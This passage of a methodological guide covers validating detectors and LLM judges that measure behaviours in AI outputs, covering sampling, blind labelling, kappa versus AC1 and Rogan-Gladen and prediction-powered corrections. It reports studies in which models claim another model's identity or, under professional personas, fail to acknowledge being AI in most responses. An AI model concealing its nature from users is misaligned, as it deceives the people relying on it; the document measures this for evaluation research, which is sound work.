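| "I am DeepSeek", several messages after the role play seemed to end | cannot tell | Use this label if the conversation doesn't show whether the fiction continues. |

The human labels have to apply to the same unit as the reported rate, whether that is a transcript or a message. Inspect Scout, the open-source tool that Dubois and colleagues used to search their transcripts, lets an evaluator label either one. But Meridian Labs' *Validation*, a page of the tool's documentation, explains that when a scanner returns several results with the same label for one transcript, the check passes if any of them matches the expected value. A scanner that found one real identity claim and wrongly flagged ten other messages would therefore pass. That is acceptable for a rate per transcript, but an evaluator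 who reports a rate per message would miss the ten errors.

### Which outputs to label

A validation set needs outputs from every model, language and prompt type that the results will mention, because a detector can be accurate on one group and poor on another. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) compared an LLM judge's scores with those of three people who hadn't seen the judge's scores. The people gave GPT models an average of 3.52 and Claude models 3.40. The judge gave them 3.85 and 3.56, more than doubling the GPT models' lead, which a check on only one family would not have shown.

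A gap in the labels can leave a study's most surprising result unsupported. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, ranks the main security risks for applications built on language models. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, compared a version of that ranking with 6,639 incident reports, which language models had sorted into categories. Misinformation came second by incidents but 13th by expert vote. Much of the incident evidence for it comes from news-style reports of AI harms, but all 323 of the study's separate precision checks were on security reports, so Lambros and Wilson had to assume a precision for the news-style reports, averaging 50% with a very wide range.

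The table shows a possible sample for the identity detector, from an invented collection of 8,000 answers. A near-match is an unflagged answer that contains another model's or company's name. The numbers in brackets are how many answers annotators read.

| Model | Language | Prompt | Flagged | Near-matches | Other unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | English | identity question | 40 (40) | 160 (50) | 800 (50) |
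| Alder | English | ordinary request | 10 (10) | 90 (50) | 900 (50) |
| Alder | Chinese | identity question | 120 (50) | 180 (50) | 700 (50) |
| Alder | Chinese | ordinary request | 15 (15) | 35 (35) | 950 (50) |
| Birch | English | identity question | 20 (20) | 130 (50) | 850 (50) |
| Birch | English | ordinary request | 5 (5) | 95 (50) | 900 (50) |
| Birch | Chinese | identity question | 30 (30) | 120 (50) | 850 (50) |
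| Birch | Chinese | ordinary request | 10 (10) | 40 (40) | 950 (50) |
| Total | | | 250 (180) | 850 (375) | 6,900 (400) |

The evaluator chooses answers at random within each cell and weights the labels by cell size when estimating precision and recall. Fifty answers from the last column are too few to estimate recall separately for each row, but they support a pooled estimate and can reveal a row where the detector fails badly. The right size for a validation set depends largely on how wide a confidence interval the evaluator can accept, though Dubois and colleagues list it as an open question.

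The set needs hard negatives, which are outputs that resemble the behaviour without showing it, such as denials, quotations and comparisons. Without them, almost any pattern would look precise. They come from the flagged answers and near-matches. The evaluator can also write some, like the nine test sentences for Alder. These invented examples can help find faults in a pattern, but they can't be used to estimate its precision.

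The last two columns are meant to reveal misses. Dubois and colleagues also advise reviewing outputs that the scanner didn't flag and, for rare behaviours, running a broader scanner first to find candidates. Here, the near-match column provides those candidates.

Many validation sets are much less systematic. Meridian Labs' documentation suggests browsing transcripts, deciding which are "good validation examples" and recording the expected result for each. It describes the set as "a rough heuristic" for how changes to a prompt affect the results. Such a set is useful for developing a scanner, but people tend to pick clear cases, so a paper shouldn't report the score as the scanner's accuracy.

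A systematic sample can also fail to represent the data. *MUSES* (Pandey, Kwon and Yu, 2026), a benchmark for recommending scientific literature, uses a classifier to find citations where a paper builds on the cited work. On 1,202 human-labelled passages, the classifier had a precision of 63% and a recall of 93%. The passages came from a sample that deliberately included extra citations of this kind, and Pandey and colleagues warn that it isn't random. If the classifier's recall and specificity stayed the same, its precision would be lower on a random sample of citations. In a separate blind check, two annotators confirmed 17 of 27 decidable passages, also 63%, but the 95% interval runs from 42% to 84%.

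### Hiding the detector's answer

Annotators shouldn't see the detector's label or any highlighted match. They are more likely to overlook the quotation mark before "I am Gemini" if those three words are highlighted, and more likely to skim an answer with no highlight and miss a claim like "The lab that released GPT-4 trained me". The evaluator should also shuffle flagged and unflagged answers together so that annotators can't infer the detector's label from the order.

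*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), on image labelling, describes how annotators tend to confirm whatever class the software proposes. It attributes this partly to the pace of the work, since most cases are clear and people get used to accepting. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that a language model's suggestions influenced crowdworkers on a deliberately ambiguous task, and leaves open whether experts would be influenced less. Counting how often people change a suggestion doesn't measure how much the suggestions influenced them. In *ROBoto2* (2025), a tool in which experts correct a model's assessments of clinical trials, the number of corrections doesn't show how many more of those assessments the experts would have disagreed with if they had worked alone.

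However, *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), a study of hate speech, concluded that showing annotators a model's hints had a negligible effect. Annotators who normally saw the hints labelled 500 new items without them, and agreement between annotators was almost the same with hints (κ = 0.59) and without (κ = 0.57). Agreement is a weak test of this, though, because it can stay high or even rise when a hint leads two people to the same wrong label. A better test would give the same items to people with and without hints and compare how often each group's labels match the hint. Until there is stronger evidence that hints are harmless, hiding the detector's answer from annotators is safer and takes almost no extra work.

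Annotators can change many of their labels after seeing a model's answer, as happened in Lambros and Wilson's answer key for the incident reports. For each of 1,200 incidents, one reviewer recorded a label from the text alone, saw the votes of three language models, and then made a final decision. The blind label differed from the models' consensus 75% of the time, but the final label differed in 553 cases, or 46%. If the 75% covers all 1,200 incidents, the reviewer initially disagreed with the models about 900 times and then adopted their answer in at least 347 of those cases.

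Some of those changes must have corrected slips, since the scheme has 20 categories with overlapping definitions. Others may reflect deference to the models, and the final labels don't distinguish the two. Lambros and Wilson published the blind label, the consensus and the final decision separately, so anyone can recalculate the results from the blind labels.

Inspect Scout also lets people add labels while they review a scanner's results. Meridian Labs' *Workflow*, the tool's user guide, calls this a natural way to work because reviewing results leads to judgements about whether the scanner is working correctly. This is convenient during development, but the labels aren't blind, so they belong in the development set.

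### Two independent annotators

At least two people should independently label a shared part of the set. With only one person's labels, it is impossible to tell whether anyone else would apply the codebook in the same way. Lambros and Wilson acknowledge this as the central limitation of their answer key. For MUSES, two annotators independently labelled 300 passages without seeing the classifier's output. They reached κ = 0.78 on whether a paper built on the cited work and κ = 0.72 on six finer-grained roles. The first figure matters more for validation because the classifier predicts only that distinction.

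UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* suggests that one annotator is enough for objective questions, such as whether an agent produced valid code, but that subjective ones may need several. An evaluator may not know in advance which kind a question is. The two people who labelled Adeniji and colleagues' logs hardly agreed on whether an agent had checked a calculator's result, although that question sounds objective. Having a second person label even 100 outputs would test whether a question is objective enough for one annotator.

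The part of the set that two people both label must include difficult cases. Mehdizadeh and colleagues had two people label 150 citations on which two language models agreed and 50 on which the models disagreed. The people agreed with each other on 90% of the first group (κ = 0.89) and 30% of the second (κ = 0.23). Since the models agreed on about 82% of the larger sample from which these citations came, human agreement across that sample would be about 79%, whereas a study that double-labelled only the easy group, where the models agreed, would have reported 90%.

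The same figures show why dropping disputed items makes a detector look more accurate than it is. The main classifier matched the label the two people agreed on for 134 of 135 citations in the first group but only 3 of 15 in the second. With the same weighting, its accuracy is about 94%, but only for the four fifths of citations on which the two people agreed.

### High agreement with a low kappa

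Kappa can be low when one label is rare, even if annotators agree on nearly every answer. In each row of this invented table, two annotators label 100 answers and disagree on four. Each annotator labels two of those four as claims.

| Both say claim | One says claim | Neither says claim | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 4 | 48 | 96% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 96% |
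| 1 | 4 | 95 | 96% | 0.31 | 0.96 | 33% |
| 0 | 4 | 96 | 96% | −0.02 | 0.96 | 0% |

In the second row, each annotator labels 3% of answers "claim". By chance they would agree on 0.03² + 0.97², or about 94.2%, of answers. Their actual agreement is 1.8 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 5.8, which gives a kappa of 0.31. The last column is the share of all "claim" labels that the other annotator matched.

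Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, it tends to appear when one of two outcomes makes up more than 60% of cases, which would include almost every behaviour that evaluators search for. The article recommends Gwet's AC1 instead, which has the same form as kappa but sets chance agreement at 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "claim" labels. This value is small when a label is rare, so AC1 stays close to raw agreement.

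The choice between Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 can change how strong the agreement in a study appears. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, four pairs of clinicians agreed on 88% to 100% of diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder. The lowest kappa was 0.565, which is "moderate" on a common scale, while AC1 for the same pair was 0.757, or "substantial". But *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that the two coefficients aren't comparable and that the scale, which was made for kappa, shouldn't be applied to AC1.

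For a rare behaviour, AC1 has the same weakness as Holley and Guilford's G. In the last row of the table, AC1 is 0.96 even though the annotators never agreed on a single claim. The low kappa is a useful warning, but it is very imprecise with so few claims, so evaluators should collect more labelled claims before blaming the annotators.

Besides the counts, the evaluator should publish the agreement on each label. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* similarly advises checking each category's contribution to kappa. *Accuracy of owner-reported diagnoses for dogs enrolled in the Dog Aging Project* reports the numbers of agreements and disagreements, percentage agreement, kappa and AC1. The evaluator should also state the mix of flagged and unflagged answers in the sample, because a sample with extra flagged answers contains more claims, which usually raises kappa even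 if the annotators are no better at their task.

### When people keep disagreeing

Disagreement between annotators may mean that the codebook is poor. The evaluator can find out by reading the disputed outputs, writing a rule that settles them and asking the annotators to label new outputs using that rule. If they disagreed about answers such as "I'm Claude. Sorry, I'm Alder", adding one sentence to the codebook should resolve the disagreement.

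If annotators still disagree after that, the behaviour may have no sharp boundary. A role play can end gradually over several messages, and no rule will identify the answer at which Alder stops speaking in character. Annotators can still agree on labels through discussion, as Boggia's did after an initial kappa of 0.35, but two other people might have settled on different ones.

Categories can also overlap by design. In the OWASP data, the classifier's precision ranged from 93% for prompt injection to 13% for attacks on the databases that store text for a model to search. Lambros and Wilson attribute much of the variation to how clearly each category's definition separates it from similar categories. A political deepfake, for instance, fits the separate categories of misinformation and weaponised use of AI, and possibly a third for ways around content filters. Allowing several labels per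 example would handle this better than forcing a choice.

With a single reviewer, however, we can't tell how much of the 13% precision is due to the category itself, because it could partly reflect that person's narrow reading of the definition. Precision by category also means little without the number of labels behind it. Another category's 33% comes from one checked incident combined with a starting assumption of even odds, and its 90% interval runs from 3% to 78%.

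Evaluators disagree about whether annotators should have to choose a single label. A forced choice is practical because each output must either count or not count towards a rate, and annotators who can always answer "cannot tell" may do so to avoid reading carefully. It also shows whether the codebook gives enough guidance to make a decision.

The opposing view is that forced choices discard information. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares forced choice with "response sets", in which a rater selects every label that seems reasonable. Suppose ten annotators all think that both labels are defensible for an answer. If they must choose one, they might split evenly, or all choose "no claim" out of caution. The even split would look like disagreement and the unanimous choice like certainty, although all ten hold the same view. In-between labels also collect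 the difficult cases for separate work, which is why *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) favours them.

The evaluator can ask labellers for every reasonable label first and then for the single best one, which gives most of the benefits of both methods. If 100 randomly chosen flags include 70 claims, 20 non-claims and 10 that labellers can't decide on, precision is between 70% and 80%. Dropping the ten undecided flags would give 78% and hide the uncertainty. If a conclusion holds at both 70% and 80%, it doesn't depend on how the undecided flags are classified.

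### Recording how disagreements were settled

Adjudication settles disputed labels, usually through a third person or discussion. Dubois and colleagues also mention majority votes and statistical models of the annotators. Whatever the method, the file should keep each annotator's original label beside the final one, with the rule that decided the case. Otherwise nobody can later measure how often annotators first agreed or tell which labels were disputed.

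The adjudicator shouldn't see the detector's label, and the evaluator shouldn't recheck only the outputs on which the human label and the detector differ. With yes-or-no labels, any change made during such a recheck makes the human label match the detector's, which raises measured accuracy. Human mistakes that happen to match the detector's label stay uncorrected.

### Keeping the set separate and up to date

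Nobody should edit the patterns after reading the errors in the validation set. With enough exceptions, a regex could label all nine of the Alder test sentences correctly and be no better on nine new ones. Choosing among patterns by their validation results has a similar effect. If 20 patterns all had a true precision of 80% and an evaluator tested each on a separate sample of 50 flags, the best would typically appear about 90% precise.

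MUSES has this weakness. Pandey and colleagues also used the 1,202 labelled passages to select their model, so the reported precision and recall are probably somewhat too high.

The two sets must also come from different prompts. If Alder gives nearly the same answer to a prompt 20 times and ten of those answers are in each set, the evaluator has already seen near-copies of the validation answers. Inspect Scout, from Meridian Labs, lets each labelled case have a split name such as "dev" or "test", but the evaluator must decide which cases go in each split.

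A new version of Alder needs new human labels even if the regex patterns stay the same, because it may phrase its claims differently. Dubois and colleagues advise also repeating the validation of an LLM judge whenever the judge model changes.

When the patterns change, the old human labels remain true because they describe the answers, not the detector. The evaluator can reuse them if nobody has used them to edit the patterns. But few of the answers that the new pattern flags may have labels. Suppose it flags 300 answers from the "other unflagged" column of the sampling table. Annotators read only 400 of the 6,900 answers in that column, so about 17 of the 300 would have labels. The evaluator should draw a new sample from the answers on which the old and new patterns differ. If the codebook changes, annotators have to relabel every answer that the new rule could affect.

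### What a paper should report

- the full codebook, including the rules for borderline cases
- the unit of labelling and the context that annotators saw
- how the evaluator chose the outputs, with the number from each model, language and prompt type, and the weights
- who labelled them, and whether they could see the detector's labels or matches
- how many outputs two people labelled independently, with the counts behind any kappa
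- the number of "cannot tell" labels and how the results treat them
- how the evaluator settled disagreements, with the original labels available
- true and false positives and negatives for every group about which the paper makes a claim, with intervals for precision and recall
- whether anyone used the validation set to edit or choose patterns, and which versions of the models and patterns it covers

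## Correcting a reported rate for detector error

An evaluator who has measured a detector's recall and specificity can use them to correct the reported rate. The standard formula comes from Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate the prevalence of a disease from the results of an imperfect screening test.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

A detector's flags are a mixture of true and false positives, so the two-by-two table gives:

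flagged rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

In the example of 10,000 responses, this is 1.6% + 0.98% = 2.58%. Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

flagged rate + specificity − 1 = true rate × (recall + specificity − 1)

Dividing by the last bracket gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

In the example, the corrected rate is 0.0158 / 0.79, or 2.0%, which is exactly right because the recall and specificity are known exactly. In practice they are estimated from a validation set, and small errors in them can change the corrected rate a lot. The table shows the same flagged rate of 2.58% corrected with slightly different values.

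| Specificity | Recall | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 3.2% |
| 99% | 80% | 2.0% |
| 98% | 80% | 0.74% |
| 97% | 80% | −0.5% |
| 99% | 70% | 2.3% |
| 99% | 90% | 1.8% |

Lowering the assumed specificity by one percentage point cuts the estimate by almost two thirds, while changing recall by ten points moves it by less than 15%. When a behaviour is rare, nearly all the text lacks it, so a one-point drop in specificity adds almost one percentage point of false positives to the flagged rate. The correction is therefore useful for rare behaviours only if the evaluator knows the specificity very precisely.

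Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to carry this uncertainty into the corrected rate. Apart from small-sample adjustments, its variance is:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × s(1 − s)/m₀ + θ² × r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r + s − 1)²

Here p is the flagged rate among n outputs and θ is the corrected rate. The evaluator measured the specificity s on m₀ labelled outputs without the behaviour, and the recall r on m₁ outputs with it. If m₀ is 300 and m₁ is 50, the 95% interval for the example runs from about 0.5% to 3.5%, and the specificity term contributes 89% of the variance. An interval that treated the detector's labels as correct would run only from 2.3% to 2.9% and would exclude the true rate.

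High agreement with human labels doesn't remove this problem. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives an example in which an LLM judge validated at "substantial agreement" would have led a researcher to publish a false finding.

False positives and false negatives cancel when the true rate is (1 − specificity) / (2 − recall − specificity), which is 4.8% for the example's detector. The flagged rate is too high when the true rate is below this value and too low when it is above. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to rates from an LLM judge that decided whether two reviewers of a paper had made the same criticism. The judge's recall was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%, so its errors cancel at about 20%. Raw rates near 20% changed by less than a percentage point, while those between 5% and 8% changed the most.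 The formula corrects a raw rate of 5% to 2.1%.

A negative corrected rate means that the flagged rate and the assumed error rates are incompatible. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrected a judge's rates separately for each catalogue the models recommended items from. For one catalogue, the specificity estimate was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The paper kept the raw rates as its main results, which was a sensible choice.

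The correction also fails if the detector flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an automatic quality check on a food-ordering agent that flagged none of 100 conversations, although human review confirmed 23 defects in them. With a flagged rate of zero, the numerator is specificity − 1, so the corrected rate can't be above zero whatever the recall.

### Unequal errors between models

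Suppose two models both show a behaviour in 10% of outputs. The detector's specificity is 99% on both, but its recall is 90% on the first model and 60% on the second, perhaps because the second uses less familiar wording. The flagged rates are 9.9% and 6.9%, so a reader would conclude that the second model behaves better.

Correcting each rate with that model's own recall gives 10% for both. But if the evaluator pools the validation data and uses the average recall, 75%, the corrected rates are 12.0% and 8.0%. The false gap grows from 3 points to 4 because the correction divides both rates by the same number, 0.74. A shared correction cannot reverse a ranking that the detector got wrong, so it would not have settled which of Young's conflicting model rankings was right.

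Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger distortion on real data. Fiedler used Mistral Large as a judge to compare the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Youden's J, which is recall + specificity − 1, is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that guesses. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

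| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | 4.8 | |
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Shared Rogan-Gladen correction | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate Rogan-Gladen corrections | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |

The raw labels already put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction more than doubled the error. With separate corrections, the result was no longer confidently wrong, but the judge was so inaccurate on Gemma's answers that the interval was useless.

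Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with an interval for the difference, before applying the same correction to them all. A large difference is a good reason not to use a shared correction, but a shared correction can still mislead when the difference is small. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero and the models' true accuracies were almost equal, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

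### One set of error rates for sixteen models

In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2026) used shared error rates to carry label error through to the study's results. Diep gave 16 open-weight models roles such as neurosurgeon or financial adviser, then asked them how they had acquired their expertise, along with three related questions. The detector, an LLM judge, labelled whether each of 19,200 responses acknowledged being an AI. Models acknowledged it in at least 99.8% of responses under neutral instructions and in 36.2% under the professional roles.

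Diep labelled 200 responses without seeing the judge's labels. Diep later replaced 23 of these responses, which came from two models. The other 177 stayed unchanged in the final data, and Diep and the judge agreed on 168 of them. The error rates, however, are based on all 200 labels and an earlier version of the judge's prompt. With that prompt, the judge wrongly flagged 7 of 87 non-disclosures and missed 2 of 113 disclosures.

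Diep then drew possible error rates from Beta distributions, which describe uncertainty about a proportion. The false positive rate (1 − specificity) came from Beta(8, 81), which has a mean of 9.0% and is based on 7 false positives and 80 true negatives, with one added to each count. The miss rate (1 − recall) came from Beta(3, 112), which was set in the same way and has a mean of 2.6%. For each of 10,000 draws, Diep used one pair of error rates in the Rogan-Gladen formula to correct every group's rate. The middle 95% of the results gives a range for each corrected rate.

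On the first question, the correction lowered the financial adviser's disclosure rate from 35.4% to 30.1%, with a range of 24.0% to 33.8%. The range covers only uncertainty about the judge's errors, because Diep held the observed rates fixed. The neurosurgeon's observed rate was 3.8%, which becomes −5.9% when corrected with the average error rates. Diep replaced negative values with zero, which gave a range of 0% to 0%, and warns against reading this as proof that no model disclosed.

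The −5.9% is strong evidence that the error rates don't fit this group. If the judge wrongly flagged 9% of non-disclosures, it would have flagged about 9% of the neurosurgeon's answers even if none disclosed anything. For the small business owner, it flagged only 0.6% of first answers, so its false positive rate on such answers must be far below 9%.

Part of the mismatch probably comes from how Diep chose the sample. The judge had flagged about half of the sampled responses under professional roles, compared with 36% of all responses under those roles. Only flagged responses can be false positives, so oversampling them inflates the false positive rate. If all seven false positives came from the professional roles, reweighting them would lower the rate from 8% to roughly 5%, which is still too high for the neurosurgeon's first answers.

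Assuming equal errors also limits what the analysis can show about differences between groups. The formula applies the same increasing linear function to every rate, so it can't change the order of the groups except by creating ties at zero. Diep's rankings holding after correction is therefore no evidence that they are right. The analysis doesn't test whether the judge makes more mistakes on some models, roles or questions than on others. The 200 labels, about 12 per model, are too few to test this, and they all come from one person.

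The main finding doesn't depend on this assumption. For the true rate under professional roles to be close to 100%, most of the responses that the judge labelled as non-disclosures would have to be disclosures. Diep found 2 disclosures among the 82 such responses in the sample. Small differences between models are much less certain.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a method from 2023, corrects a rate without estimating recall or specificity. The evaluator has people label a small random sample and runs the detector on everything. The sample shows how far the detector's rate is from the human rate, and the evaluator applies that difference to the rest:

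estimate = flagged share of the unlabelled outputs + (human rate − flagged share) in the labelled sample

Suppose people label a random 500 of the 10,000 responses and find the behaviour in 10 (2.0%), while the detector flags 13 of the same 500 (2.6%). The detector flags 2.58% of the other 9,500. The corrected estimate is 2.58% + (2.0% − 2.6%) = 1.98%.

A refinement called PPI++ chooses how much weight to give the detector:

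estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (flagged share of the unlabelled outputs − flagged share in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 leaves the detector out. The best value here is about 0.59. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for yes-or-no labels and large samples, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any standard method can be. PPI++ with the best λ is also equivalent to a simpler calculation, which multiplies the flagged share by the detector's precision, multiplies the unflagged share by the proportion of misses in it, and adds the two results. In the example, that is 2.58% × 62% + 97.42% × 0.41%, or 2.0%. An evaluator who has sampled flagged and unflagged outputs separately can use this version directly.

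The table applies Chen and colleagues' variance formulas to the example. The margins are rough because a random sample of 500 contains only about ten cases of the behaviour.

| Method, with 500 random human labels | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±1.2 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±1.3 points |
| PPI | ±1.1 points |
| PPI++ | ±0.9 points |

The Rogan-Gladen correction estimates the rate slightly less well than human labels alone, even though the detector's specificity is 99%. PPI++ gives the best estimate, and matching it without the detector would take a human-labelled sample of about 930.

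PPI requires the labelled outputs to be a random sample of the collection being measured. Suppose the evaluator reuses labels from a collection where 20% of responses show the behaviour. With the same recall and specificity, the detector would flag 16.8% of those responses. PPI would add the 3.2-point difference to the new collection's flagged rate of 2.58% and report 5.8%, almost three times the true rate of 2.0%. Rogan-Gladen would still give 2.0%. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason, but it loses this advantage if recall or specificity also changes between collections, which the medical evidence on easy and borderline cases suggests will often happen.

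Researchers have begun to adapt PPI to the ways people collect labels for language models. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) covers rankings where earlier human votes determine which models people compare next, violating the usual assumption of a fixed sampling plan. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) addresses the problem of a weak judge, GPT-5.2, which agreed with people on only 68% of comparisons between chatbots. The paper trains a classifier to predict where the judge and people will agree, and uses those predictions to filter the judge's labels. Arawjo's software applies PPI to common statistical tests, so an evaluator can compare models without treating the judge's labels as human ones.

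### When to label a random sample and ignore the detector

A correction can't get much information out of a poor detector. Chen and colleagues tested two LLM judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. They used 10% of the votes, between 41 and 49 per pair of models, as the human labels. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen and 27 to 30 with PPI++. The usual formula, applied to that many human labels alone, gives a width of about 24 to 26 points, so the judges seem to have added nothing.

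Lee and colleagues found a similar result with the Rogan-Gladen correction. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena would have improved on using the same number of human labels directly, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. Their formula implies that a detector with equal recall and specificity needs more than 85% on both to improve on human labels alone, even when half of all outputs show the behaviour. At a prevalence of 2%, it needs about 98% on both.

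For PPI, Arawjo suggests checking the squared correlation between the detector's labels and the human labels. A judge is worth using at about 0.4 or above and too poor below 0.2. The detector in the example scores 0.49. Arawjo's software does not calculate a correction from fewer than 15 human labels.

A random sample is also simpler when the behaviour is common. If a model refuses about 30% of requests, labelling 300 random outputs by hand gives the rate to within about 5 points, without having to validate a detector or assume anything about its errors. A detector is more useful for a behaviour found in one output in a thousand, because 300 random outputs would usually contain no examples. The evaluator can then confirm cases among the flagged outputs, but still has to sample the unflagged ones.

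Comparisons between models often favour direct labelling too. An evaluator who can't assume that the detector has the same error rates on every model needs human labels for each model's outputs anyway. If those outputs were sampled at random, the labels give an unbiased rate for each model. Running PPI++ on the same labels can then narrow the confidence intervals with little extra work, provided the detector is good enough on each model.
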